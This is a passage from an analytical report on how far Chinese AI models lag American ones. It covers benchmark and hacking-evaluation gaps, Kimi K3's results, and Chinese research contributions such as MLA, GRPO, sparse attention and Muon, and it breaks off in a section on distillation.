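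Comparing Chinese launches with one another is fairer. The gap was about 3 points at the launch of R1, 7 at V3.2 and 6 at both Kimi K2.5 and K2.6. At Kimi K3's launch in July 2026, it was about 4.5 points, going by scaling01's estimates. So the gap shrank in 2026 but was still wider than at R1's launch. These gaps are imprecise, since the error range for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159 points. However, the errors of different models are probably related, which would make the gaps more reliable than the individual scores.

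The lag in months fell faster than the gap in points. Measured from the first American model with a higher score, V3.2 was about 7.5 months behind at launch and Kimi K2.6 was 5 months behind. The gap in points fell by only an eighth, from 7.0 to 6.1. The rest of the drop in the lag came from faster improvement in American models, which needed less time to gain the same number of points. A shorter lag therefore doesn't always mean that the follower has caught up in capability.

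### Where the 3 percent came from

China Daily's October figure of about 3 percent comes from a report that Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, published on October 5. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) gives the scores behind it in *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks. Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The 2.3-point difference is 2.8 percent of the higher score.

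The LiveBench gap is a different measurement from Stanford's 2.7 percent, which used people's votes, although China Daily reports both in the same article. LiveBench scores do have a natural zero, so a percentage gap between them is meaningful. If the scores are treated as chances of success, the gap is also small in odds, at about 5.0 to 1 for the American model and about 4.3 to 1 for DeepSeek.

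Earlier figures in the series also show the gap shrinking. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the preceding twelve months, then fell to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2. A drop from 15 percent to 3 percent within one year is too large to dismiss as noise.

But V4.1 Flash was only sixth on LiveBench. The five models above it, all from outside China, led it by at most 2.3 points, which suggests that the benchmark no longer separates the best models very well. Only three of the top 15 were Chinese. The choice of test also matters, because Artificial Analysis rated some other Chinese models above DeepSeek's. Lea himself warned that such rankings change. The series is decent evidence of a trend on one benchmark, but it can't be converted into months of lag.

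### The lag in hacking skills

UK AISI's two estimates are the best evidence of a shrinking lag in any single field, because the same institute measured both periods with similar tests. It gave each model 70 short tasks, from ones suited to a technically trained beginner to ones that normally require an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

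GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both Chinese models did worse on long tasks. One test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in this field even when it was new.

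The institute treats the long tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model can also stall in them either because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The range of 4 to 7 months is for GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek's lag on long tasks was larger.

The institute's other estimates fit these numbers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used data from outside the institute to put the general gap between open-weight and closed models at four to eight months, and found that it had narrowed over two years. In June 2026 Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, estimated the gap at five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

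In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the biggest jumps in hacking skill that UK AISI had measured. No open-weight model in AISI's comparison had reached that level, so the backward-looking measure of the lag did not yet reflect the jumps. If Chinese developers need a year to match them, the lag will grow, but whether that will happen can't be predicted from the results so far.

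### Kimi K3's results

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. The first scores suggested that China had caught up. K3 came second on an index from the testing company Vals AI, third on Artificial Analysis' index, and first in Frontend Code Arena, which compares web pages built by models. When Interconnects ranked developers by their best model, Moonshot came third, ahead of SpaceXAI, Meta and Google, so only two American companies held a lead that month.

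Moonshot also published results for 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 pointed out, the selection was lopsided. Twenty-four of the benchmarks involved images or agent tasks, while none covered hacking, very long documents or research-level mathematics. K3's wins over GPT-5.6 Sol on most of the benchmarks are evidence about programming and using software tools, but not about general capability.

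K3 did worse on independent tests in the missing fields. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, some at research level, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. In July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3's hacking skills. K3 scored 32 percent on the main benchmark and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In the simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted, but more testing is unlikely to eliminate a difference that large.

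To get an overall figure, scaling01 combined Epoch AI's first results with some of Moonshot's own and calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3. That score falls between those of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on February 5, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, which gives the lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. This range understates the uncertainty because it reflects only the choice between those two models. The score's 90 percent interval was 153.9 to 158.2, which corresponds to a lag of roughly seven months at the low end and three at the high end, based on Epoch AI's May scores.

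Before Epoch AI's results arrived, scaling01 predicted an ECI of 158.3 for K3, based on its standing on Artificial Analysis' index and the relation between the two scales for earlier models. The calculated score was almost three points lower. The difference was within the prediction's margin of error, but it is also what one would expect from a model that is better at Artificial Analysis' tasks than at others. In October, SCSP quoted scores of 158 for K3 and 163 for Fable 5. Both are higher than in July, but the 5-point gap is almost unchanged.

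Experts disagreed about what these results meant. Interconnects called K3 "a true frontier model". Clark, in *Import AI 465*, ranked it close to the best American models but suspected that Moonshot had tuned it to popular benchmarks at some cost to its other abilities. He co-founded Anthropic and so has an interest in the matter, but the results outside Moonshot's list look more like his description. They don't show whether tuning was the cause, because a developer that cares more about programming than mathematics would produce the same pattern.

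### Why one forecast shows China overtaking

scaling01 extended each country's trend into the future on both scales and got opposite answers. On Artificial Analysis' index, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot alone passes Anthropic in February 2027. On the ECI, the lines never cross.

On Artificial Analysis' index, Chinese developers have been improving faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, which a follower must do to overtake the leader. The index's ceiling of 100 can narrow the gap, because the leader's gains must shrink as it gets close to the top, but it can't put the follower ahead. If both countries followed the same curve a few months apart, the follower would get closer without ever passing. When scaling01 converted the scores to a scale without a ceiling, the peak rates of improvement of Moonshot and Z.ai were still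 higher than those of the American developers.

The content of the index is a better explanation. It leans towards short programming problems and agent tasks, and developers can see which skills such tests reward and train for them with reinforcement learning. Distillation may have helped too. The comparison is also somewhat selective, because Moonshot and Z.ai are the two Chinese developers whose scores rose fastest.

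On the ECI, which covers a wider range of tests, no Chinese developer was improving as fast as Anthropic, which was gaining 25 points a year, or 18 if Mythos Preview is left out. Z.ai was gaining 16 points a year, and OpenAI and Moonshot were each gaining about 14.

The ECI is the better guide to general capability, so its projection deserves more weight, but neither projection deserves much. Each line is based on a small number of models, and the data ended the day after a major Chinese launch, when China's position looked strongest. Two months later, K3 ranked only ninth on Artificial Analysis' index.

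The trend lines also treat the two countries' progress as independent. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the important question is how the gap would change if American developers slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into what is homegrown and what is derived from the United States, for example through distillation or smuggled chips. If the American-derived share is large, an American slowdown would also slow China, and Chinese developers would take longer to catch up than their past speed suggests.

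### Stronger models that the public can't use

The forward-looking lag to Mythos Preview, nearly nine months on Moonshot's trend line, is longer and less certain than K3's backward-looking lag of about five months. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at about 161, and the 90 percent interval for Moonshot to reach that score runs from early November 2026 to late February 2027. Z.ai would reach it around December 31, with an interval from late October to late April.

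The American releases that followed K3 are consistent with scaling01's suspicion that developers were holding back stronger models in July. They don't prove it, since a company could have just begun testing a model in July and finished it two months later. If the suspicion was right, K3's third place partly reflected the timing of American releases.

### The position in December 2026

Chinese developers have released several models since K3. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and GLM-5.4 on November 23, and DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in between. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. This efficiency claim does not show how GLM-5.4 compares with the newest American models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2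 Astra, on the same tests. Both American models are newer than all the estimates above, including Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 percent, so those estimates can't be assumed to hold in December.

The lag also grows by a month every month until a better Chinese model comes out, but evaluators usually measure it on the day of a Chinese release. K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind in mid-July. If no later Chinese model had a higher ECI, China's best public model in early December would be at a level that American models had passed nine to ten months before. The true lag is probably shorter, because V4.1 Flash ranked higher on LiveBench than any Chinese model since R1, and GLM-5.4 may also be better than K3. Quoting K3's five months as China's lag in December assumes that these newer models kept up with the American ones.

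In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach 9 months. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) attributes the same number to DeepSeek's researchers, who estimated internally in October that their lag would grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if they lost all access to distillation.

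The estimate is worth taking seriously because DeepSeek's researchers know how they train their models and have little reason to exaggerate their dependence on American ones. But it assumes a complete cut-off, which would be hard to achieve, and it applies to only one company. Its starting point of 3 to 6 months is also doubtful. DeepSeek gave the same range for V4 in April, when the model was about 8 months behind by CAISI's tests and about 9 months behind by the ECI. By those measures, the lag of DeepSeek's best model was already close to the one that the warning describes as a danger.

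Release schedules show firmer signs of a slowdown. Z.ai had planned to launch its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that American companies' defences against distillation had contributed to the delay and that new limits on renting chips abroad could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

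Longer intervals between releases would raise the lag even if each new model launched as close to the frontier as before. Suppose a developer always launches its models five months behind the frontier. If it launches one every six months, its lag grows from 5 months to 11 before the next model arrives, and averages 8. If it launches one every twelve months, its lag grows to 17 months and averages 11. China's lag would rise by less, since other Chinese developers release models in the meantime, but several of them face the same restrictions.

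### Size and trend by field

The lag is smallest in programming, where it is also shrinking most clearly. GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding in June, according to ChinaTechNews. A month later K3 led in building web pages and matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write efficient code for AI chips. On Artificial Analysis' index, K3 was less than two months behind American models with similar scores and 2.9 months behind the trend line. The lag is probably longer for large projects. When CAISI asked models to rewrite whole programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 16 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody has published a comparable score for an earlier Chinese model, so it is unclear whether that gap is shrinking.

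Judging by FrontierMath, China's lag in mathematics was at least seven months when K3 launched. One model's result on one benchmark can't show whether the lag is shrinking. Competition problems can't show this either, because the best models from both countries now solve nearly all of them. Yu Xiaohui, the former president of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker in more demanding reasoning. That fits the math results, where Chinese models do about as well as US models on competition problems but trail on FrontierMath.

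There is less evidence on abstract reasoning. V4 Pro scored 17 percentage points below Opus 4.6 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Opus 4.6 was eleven weeks older, so the lag in April was more than two and a half months, though this comparison can't show how much more. Moonshot left such puzzles out of its list for K3, so the trend is unknown here too.

In hacking, the lag shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months by June 2026. K3 then improved on GLM-5.2 but remained far below the American models that had made the jump in April. If a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview's hacking skills before the end of 2026, it will be less than nine months behind. Each month without such a model makes it more likely that the lag in hacking has started to grow again.

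## What have Chinese labs added to model research?

Chinese labs have done a good deal of core model research. Since 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have published methods that reduce memory use, reduce computation or make training more stable, and competitors have built on several of them. It is more doubtful whether any Chinese lab has originated something as important as the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, which Google introduced in 2017.

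### Multi-head latent attention

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention compares the current token with earlier ones. Each earlier token has two lists of numbers: a key, which determines how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The model stores these lists as it writes an answer so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with the text and can fill a chip's memory.

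DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in 2024 to shrink the cache. MLA compresses the information about each token into one short list, stores only that list, and can expand it into keys and values later. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the settings needed to calculate the savings. V3 has 128 attention heads, which are copies of the mechanism that run side by side, and each head uses a key and a value of 128 numbers. Standard attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. MLA stores 512 numbers for the compressed list and 64 for the token's position, a total of 576, or about 57 times fewer. Across V3's 61 layers, at two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens would need about 512 gigabytes with standard attention and 9 with MLA.

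The model doesn't need to expand the lists while it generates text. If q is the current token's query, c is a stored list and W is the matrix that expands c into a key, the relevance score is q · (Wc), which equals (Wᵀq) · c. The model can therefore convert one query instead of thousands of keys. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes both the expanded and the compressed forms. An earlier DeepSeek model used the expanded form for training and reading prompts, and the compressed form for generating text.

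The factor of 57 overstates MLA's advantage over its real competition, because many developers had already replaced standard attention with a version in which groups of heads share keys and values. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions eight groups with 128 numbers each as a common setting. For keys and values together, that comes to 2,048 numbers per token and layer, only 3.6 times as many as MLA stores. DeepSeek also argues for MLA on quality, which the V3 report describes as comparable to that of standard attention.

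DeepSeek's own team developed multi-head latent attention (MLA) when the company had no outside shareholders, so the money presumably came from Liang Wenfeng and his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Moonshot later used MLA in its Kimi models, and the French developer Mistral used it in Mistral Large 3.

### Reinforcement learning without a second model

During reinforcement learning, the training algorithm has to judge whether an answer was better or worse than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm, trains a second model to predict the score an answer will get. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) objected that this second model is usually about as large as the first, so it needs a lot of memory and computing power. It is also hard to train, because usually only the finished answer gets a score.

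Their alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the language model answer each question several times and uses the group's average score as the expectation. An answer with score r gets the advantage

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The algorithm makes every token of the correct answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. It limits the size of each change, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference version.

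If all four attempts get the same score, the formula gives 0/0 and there is nothing to learn from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant, DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Researchers have also argued about dividing by the standard deviation, since it gives rare successes extra weight. One correct answer among 64 would have an advantage of 7.9, compared with 1.73 for one among four. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats two well-known successors to GRPO as different ways of handling the standard deviation.

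Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 attempts at each. The model's score rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, which contains competition problems, and from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, which contains school word problems. It also improved on a Chinese mathematics test that was not a source of training questions. These figures compare the model before and after training, so they show that GRPO works but not that it works better than PPO. GRPO does use fewer computing resources than PPO, because it leaves out the second model.

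DeepSeek later trained R1 with GRPO, and *Reasoning Curriculum* attributes the method's popularity to its efficiency and R1's success. In 2025, researchers at Meta used GRPO to train a Llama model to repair software, in a project called SWE-RL. Shao, Wang and a third core contributor did the original work as interns at DeepSeek, and all three listed Tsinghua University or Peking University as an additional affiliation. They used training software from High-Flyer.

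### Keeping the experts equally busy

A mixture-of-experts model splits much of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Google researchers developed this approach years before DeepSeek existed. DeepSeek's V3 has 256 experts in most layers, and a router picks the 8 with the highest scores for each token. One more expert is always active. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token.

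V3's pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the 6 × N × D rule. Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, would have needed 11 times as many for the same text. V3 still scored higher on MATH in DeepSeek's tests of the two pretrained models, 61.6 to 49.0. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour. That figure excludes the earlier research and trial runs, which may well have cost much more.

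Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. This overloads the chips that hold those experts while other chips sit idle, and the remaining experts get little training. The usual remedy was to add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text.

DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top eight. After every training step, the program lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises the bias of underused ones by the same amount. Suppose an overloaded expert scores 0.62 for some token and an underused one scores 0.60. After eleven steps, their adjusted scores are 0.609 and 0.611, so the token goes to the second expert. The bias affects only which experts are picked, and the original scores still determine how much each one contributes to the result.

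DeepSeek compared the two remedies in models with about 229 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a math test, the model with biases scored 74.5 and the one with penalties scored 70.7. On a programming test, they scored 46.3 and 40.2. The model with biases did slightly worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Another experiment in the same report suggests that the biases were not essential. When DeepSeek applied the old penalty to a whole batch of text sequences, rather than to each sequence separately as before, small models reached the same prediction error as with biases. Both methods seem to help because they balance the load over the batch while letting individual texts use the experts unevenly, so that experts can specialise.

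### Attention to selected parts of a long text

MLA makes the cache smaller, but the model still compares each new token with all earlier ones. In *Native Sparse Attention* (2025), researchers from DeepSeek and Peking University, including Liang, described a model that learns from the start of training to look at only part of the text. It combines rough summaries of groups of tokens with a close look at selected ones. They reported that it matched or beat full attention on general and long-text benchmarks and ran much faster on 64,000-token texts, in both training and use.

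DeepSeek Sparse Attention followed later in 2025. It selects tokens with a small, cheap component called the indexer, which rates every earlier token and keeps those with the highest ratings. V4 goes further by summarising the text before searching it. In some layers, compressed sparse attention merges each small group of tokens into one entry, and the indexer rates the entries. The rating that token t gives to entry s is

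I(t, s) = Σₕ wₕ · max(0, qₕ · kₛ),

where each head h of the indexer has its own query qₕ and weight wₕ, and kₛ is the key of the entry. V4 alternates these layers with others that merge much larger groups and attend to all of the resulting entries. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most.

DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per token that V3.2 needs and 10 percent of the cache, even though it uses 49 billion parameters per token to V3.2's 37 billion. V4's cache is about 2 percent of the size of one that uses the common eight-group setting.

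Other researchers have begun to build on this design. *LeanSparse* (2026) moves most of V4's cache from the AI chip to the host computer's ordinary memory. This is practical because each step reads only a small part of the cache.

### Muon, an American optimiser at Chinese scale

An optimiser is the algorithm that turns the errors in each batch of predictions into changes to the parameters. For years, nearly all developers used one called AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. In 2024, Keller Jordan and colleagues in the United States published an alternative, Muon, which treats each matrix of parameters as a whole.

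A typical update changes a matrix strongly in a few directions and barely at all in the others. Muon evens out these strengths by applying a formula to the update several times. In the last steps of DeepSeek's version, a strength of x becomes 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵, so 0.9 becomes 1.002 and 1 stays at 1.

*AdaMuon* (2025) describes problems that Muon caused in large models. The parameters could grow too large for the 16-bit number format to represent precisely. Muon also works only on matrices, so developers had to run Adam alongside it for the other parameters and tune two learning rates. Moonshot's researchers published solutions to both problems in 2025. They kept the parameters small by shrinking them slightly at every step, as AdamW does, and multiplied the update of each m × n matrix by 0.2 × √max(m, n) so that both optimizers could use the same learning rate.

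That factor follows from a short calculation. After Muon evens out the update to an m × n matrix, the update has min(m, n) directions of strength 1, so the squares of its entries add up to min(m, n). The root-mean-square size of an entry is therefore √(min(m, n) / mn) = 1 / √max(m, n). Multiplying by Moonshot's factor makes it 0.2 for a matrix of any shape. AdamW's updates are about the same size, so developers can use one learning rate for all of a model's parameters.

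Moonshot tested the Muon optimiser on Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model that it trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. In Moonshot's scaling experiments, Muon needed about half as much computing as AdamW for the same result. The advantage is smaller in post-training. *MuonAll* (2025) notes that the two optimisers performed equally well when Moonshot fine-tuned a public model that others had pretrained.

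Moonshot's competitors adopted the improved Muon quickly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the models trained with Muon. DeepSeek used AdamW for V3 but switched to Muon for most of V4, and it cites Moonshot's paper for both changes to the optimizer. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), DeepSeek scales the updates by 0.18 instead of Moonshot's 0.2. DeepSeek has strong researchers and no reason to flatter a competitor, so its choice is good evidence that the method works. Moonshot paid for the research as a venture-backed startup, more than a year before the state-owned operator China Mobile invested in the company.

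### What V4 and K3 kept or replaced

DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 both descend from V3's design, but they have moved away from it in different directions.

| | DeepSeek V3 (2024) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | Kimi K3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in total | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters per token | 37 billion | 49 billion | 104 billion |
| Attention | MLA | Two kinds of compressed attention, one of them sparse | Kimi Delta Attention in 69 layers, gated MLA in 24 |
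| Connections between layers | Standard | Constrained hyper-connections | Attention Residuals |
| Balancing of experts | Biases | Biases | Quantile Balancing |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Mostly Muon | Per-Head Muon |

Moonshot therefore kept MLA in some layers after DeepSeek itself had replaced it. Most of K3's layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which doesn't store keys and values for every token. Codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that each head instead has a single table of 128 × 128 numbers. For each new token, the model scales down the table's numbers slightly, looks up the value stored under the token's key, and writes in only the difference between that value and the new one.

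The table has 16,384 numbers however long the text is. A standard head of the same width adds 256 numbers per token, so it takes more space than the table after 64 tokens and 15,625 times as much after a million. But a fixed-size table can't retain every detail of a long text, so K3 uses MLA in every fourth layer and in the last one. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports this pattern, based on the released configuration. Moonshot had tried the same pattern in a model with 48 billion parameters, 1/58 the size of K3, and its paper, *Kimi Linear*, reported that the combination did better than full attention in fair comparisons.

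Both companies also changed how information passes from layer to layer. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. Hyper-connections, an earlier invention, replace the total with several parallel streams and mix them between layers. DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable in models with many layers. If the mixing strengthened the signal by 5 percent per layer, the signal would be almost 19 times as strong after 60 layers. DeepSeek solved this by allowing no negative numbers in the mixing matrix and making each row and column add up to 1, so the mixing can't amplify the signal.

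Moonshot's Attention Residuals let each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on. This gives small but consistent improvements and adds about 4 percent to the cost of training and 2 percent to that of use, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

K3 activates 16 of 896 experts per token, a much smaller share than V3's 8 of 256, which makes balancing harder. Moonshot replaced DeepSeek's gradual bias updates with a method that calculates the allocation directly from the distribution of the router's scores. This removes a sensitive setting that developers had to tune. According to the figures in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, the experts work on compressed lists of 3,584 numbers instead of 7,168. Raschka describes this compression as essentially the same as a design in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

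Moonshot reported in its launch announcement, Kimi (2026), that K3's overall scaling efficiency was about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2. If so, K3's recipe needs only about 40 percent as much computing to reach the same performance as K2's. But the figure is Moonshot's own, and it combines improvements in data, training and architecture, so it doesn't show how much any one invention contributed.

DeepSeek also worked on moving data between chips. An expert on another chip can't start until its input arrives, so V4 splits the experts into small groups and computes one group while the next group's data is on its way. With this overlap, the model ran 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast in ordinary use as a strong version without it, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Each pairing of a token with an expert takes 6,144 operations per byte of data sent, so a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second needs a connection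 of only about 163 gigabytes a second to avoid waiting for data. The research is especially useful in China because the H800 chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules had slower connections than the originals.

DeepSeek also changed its post-training recipe. It now uses GRPO to train separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and programming. It then distills these specialists into a single model, which generates its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to each token.

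### Alibaba and Z.ai

Alibaba's best-documented contribution to architecture is gated attention, which Zihan Qiu, Junyang Lin and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 (cited in *SSA*, 2025). The weights an attention head gives to earlier tokens must add up to 1, so even when none of those tokens is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere, often to the first token. A gate multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which lets the model reduce that head's contribution.

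K3's MLA layers have gates, and so does Muse Glimmer, a Meta model that Raschka has also examined, but this does not prove that their developers took the idea from Alibaba. DeepSeek addressed the same problem differently in V4, using a technique for which it cites OpenAI, among others.

Z.ai has been better at combining methods than at originating them, at least in architecture. Its GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's KDA with DeepSeek's MLA, sparse attention and constrained hyper-connections. Moonshot also adopted a DeepSeek method in K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026. In the 24 layers where K3 used MLA, K3.1 Pro uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which selects at most 2,048 earlier positions for each token. Near the end of a million-token text, those layers do the full attention calculation on about one in 500 of the earlier tokens.

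Chinese companies shared their ideas by publishing papers and model weights, which helps explain how several of them stayed close to the frontier with limited computing. Each could test a few ideas and take the rest from its competitors. A government could encourage such openness, but the technical record contains no sign that officials assigned research problems to particular labs.

### How original is this work?

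The strongest argument against calling this work original is that all of these methods improve on existing ones. KDA extends Gated DeltaNet, which Songlin Yang, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed in late 2024 with two Nvidia researchers. Interconnects credits academic researchers with much of the progress on this family of designs, and notes that Alibaba's Qwen and the American model Olmo Hybrid use close relatives of KDA. Yang also co-wrote both *Kimi Linear* and the gated attention paper. It is therefore hard to separate Chinese from American research, even in K3's most distinctive component.

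Much of the work also shares the aim of getting more out of scarce computing. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that China's relative research emphasis on topics such as compression and efficient use of models grew after the 2022 export controls. The timing is consistent with the chip shortage steering researchers towards efficiency, but doesn't prove that it did. If it did, American policy may have influenced the direction of this research as much as Beijing's plans.

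scaling01 doubts that K3 is impressive even as an efficient design. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on most of Moonshot's chosen benchmarks, but Opus 4.8 may have only about 1.5 trillion parameters, going by a remark from the head of the software company Cursor. K3 also has to write more than the American models to reach comparable answers. The comparison of sizes is weak evidence, however, because Anthropic has never published the number and total parameters matter less for cost than the parameters used per token.

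A method can be derivative and still be an advance. Muon existed before Moonshot worked on it, but it wasn't ready for the largest models, and working out the missing steps was research. The best evidence for the value of the Chinese methods is that well-informed competitors chose them over alternatives. In most well-documented cases, Chinese companies adopted each other's methods, with GRPO as the clearest exception. Foreign researchers have started to build on KDA too. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from an American developer, cites Kimi K2 and *Kimi Linear*, but this doesn't show that Arcee used anything from them.

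Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can say exactly how much Chinese labs have added to model research, because these three companies publish little about how their models work. They may have adopted MLA or GRPO without saying so, in which case the Chinese labs deserve more credit than they get. They may equally have discovered the same techniques earlier and kept them secret.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese labs had shown they could catch up, but not that they could invent something new that goes beyond the frontier, such as the transformer. Hassabis runs a competitor, and the transformer came from Google, but leading Chinese researchers have been similarly critical. Liang told the Chinese outlet Waves in 2024 that the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation. Junyang Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen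 team, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that a Chinese company had at most a 20 percent chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years. Lin partly blamed a shortage of computing power, saying that Chinese labs used most of theirs to serve customers while American labs could devote large amounts to next-generation research.

The development of reasoning models supports Hassabis's view. OpenAI showed with o1 in 2024 that training a model to reason at length before answering could greatly improve its results, and DeepSeek followed with R1 within months. Interconnects describes R1 as an extremely quick change of direction, faster than many American companies managed, and K3 as good execution in areas already known to matter. It also suspects that Chinese labs need less money partly because catching up costs less than inventing the next paradigm. R1 was still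 a considerable achievement, because DeepSeek published a method that others could use and based it on GRPO, which it had developed before o1 appeared.

On the evidence so far, Chinese labs have made important improvements within paradigms that began elsewhere, which is enough to count as core model research. Judging by the papers, private companies did and funded most of the work. The clearest public-sector link is through universities, which supplied co-authors for *Native Sparse Attention* and the interns behind GRPO. State support was much more visible in European research on KDA. *Complex KDA* (2026) acknowledges funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation and the European Commission, and time on publicly funded supercomputers in four countries.

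## How much of the catch-up comes from training on American models' outputs?

Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. This has probably saved them months of work, but nobody has measured how much time it saved. The architectures and optimisers that Chinese labs published can't have come from distillation, since a model's answers don't reveal how its developer built it. Distillation is an alternative explanation mainly for progress in post-training, where a model learns to reason, program and use tools.

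### What a model's outputs can teach

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that outsiders can't do this with closed models, because the companies that sell access give customers only text, without the necessary probabilities. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, the original method minimises −Σ p(v) log q(v) at each position. With text alone, the developer minimises −log q(y), where y is the token the teacher sampled. Averaged over many answers the two are equal, so a developer can make up for the missing probabilities with more examples.

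A model's answers are the easiest output to use for training. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and building 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters found the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

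Written-out reasoning is more useful for training a model than a bare answer, because the model can learn the steps. American companies usually hide this reasoning, and Lambert thinks that data without it would be very hard to train on (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*).

During reinforcement learning, a developer can also use a stronger model to grade work that a program cannot check, such as a legal summary, against a list of criteria. Lambert doubts that Chinese labs do much of this with the best American models, because the grades are unreliable and grading so many attempts would cost too much.

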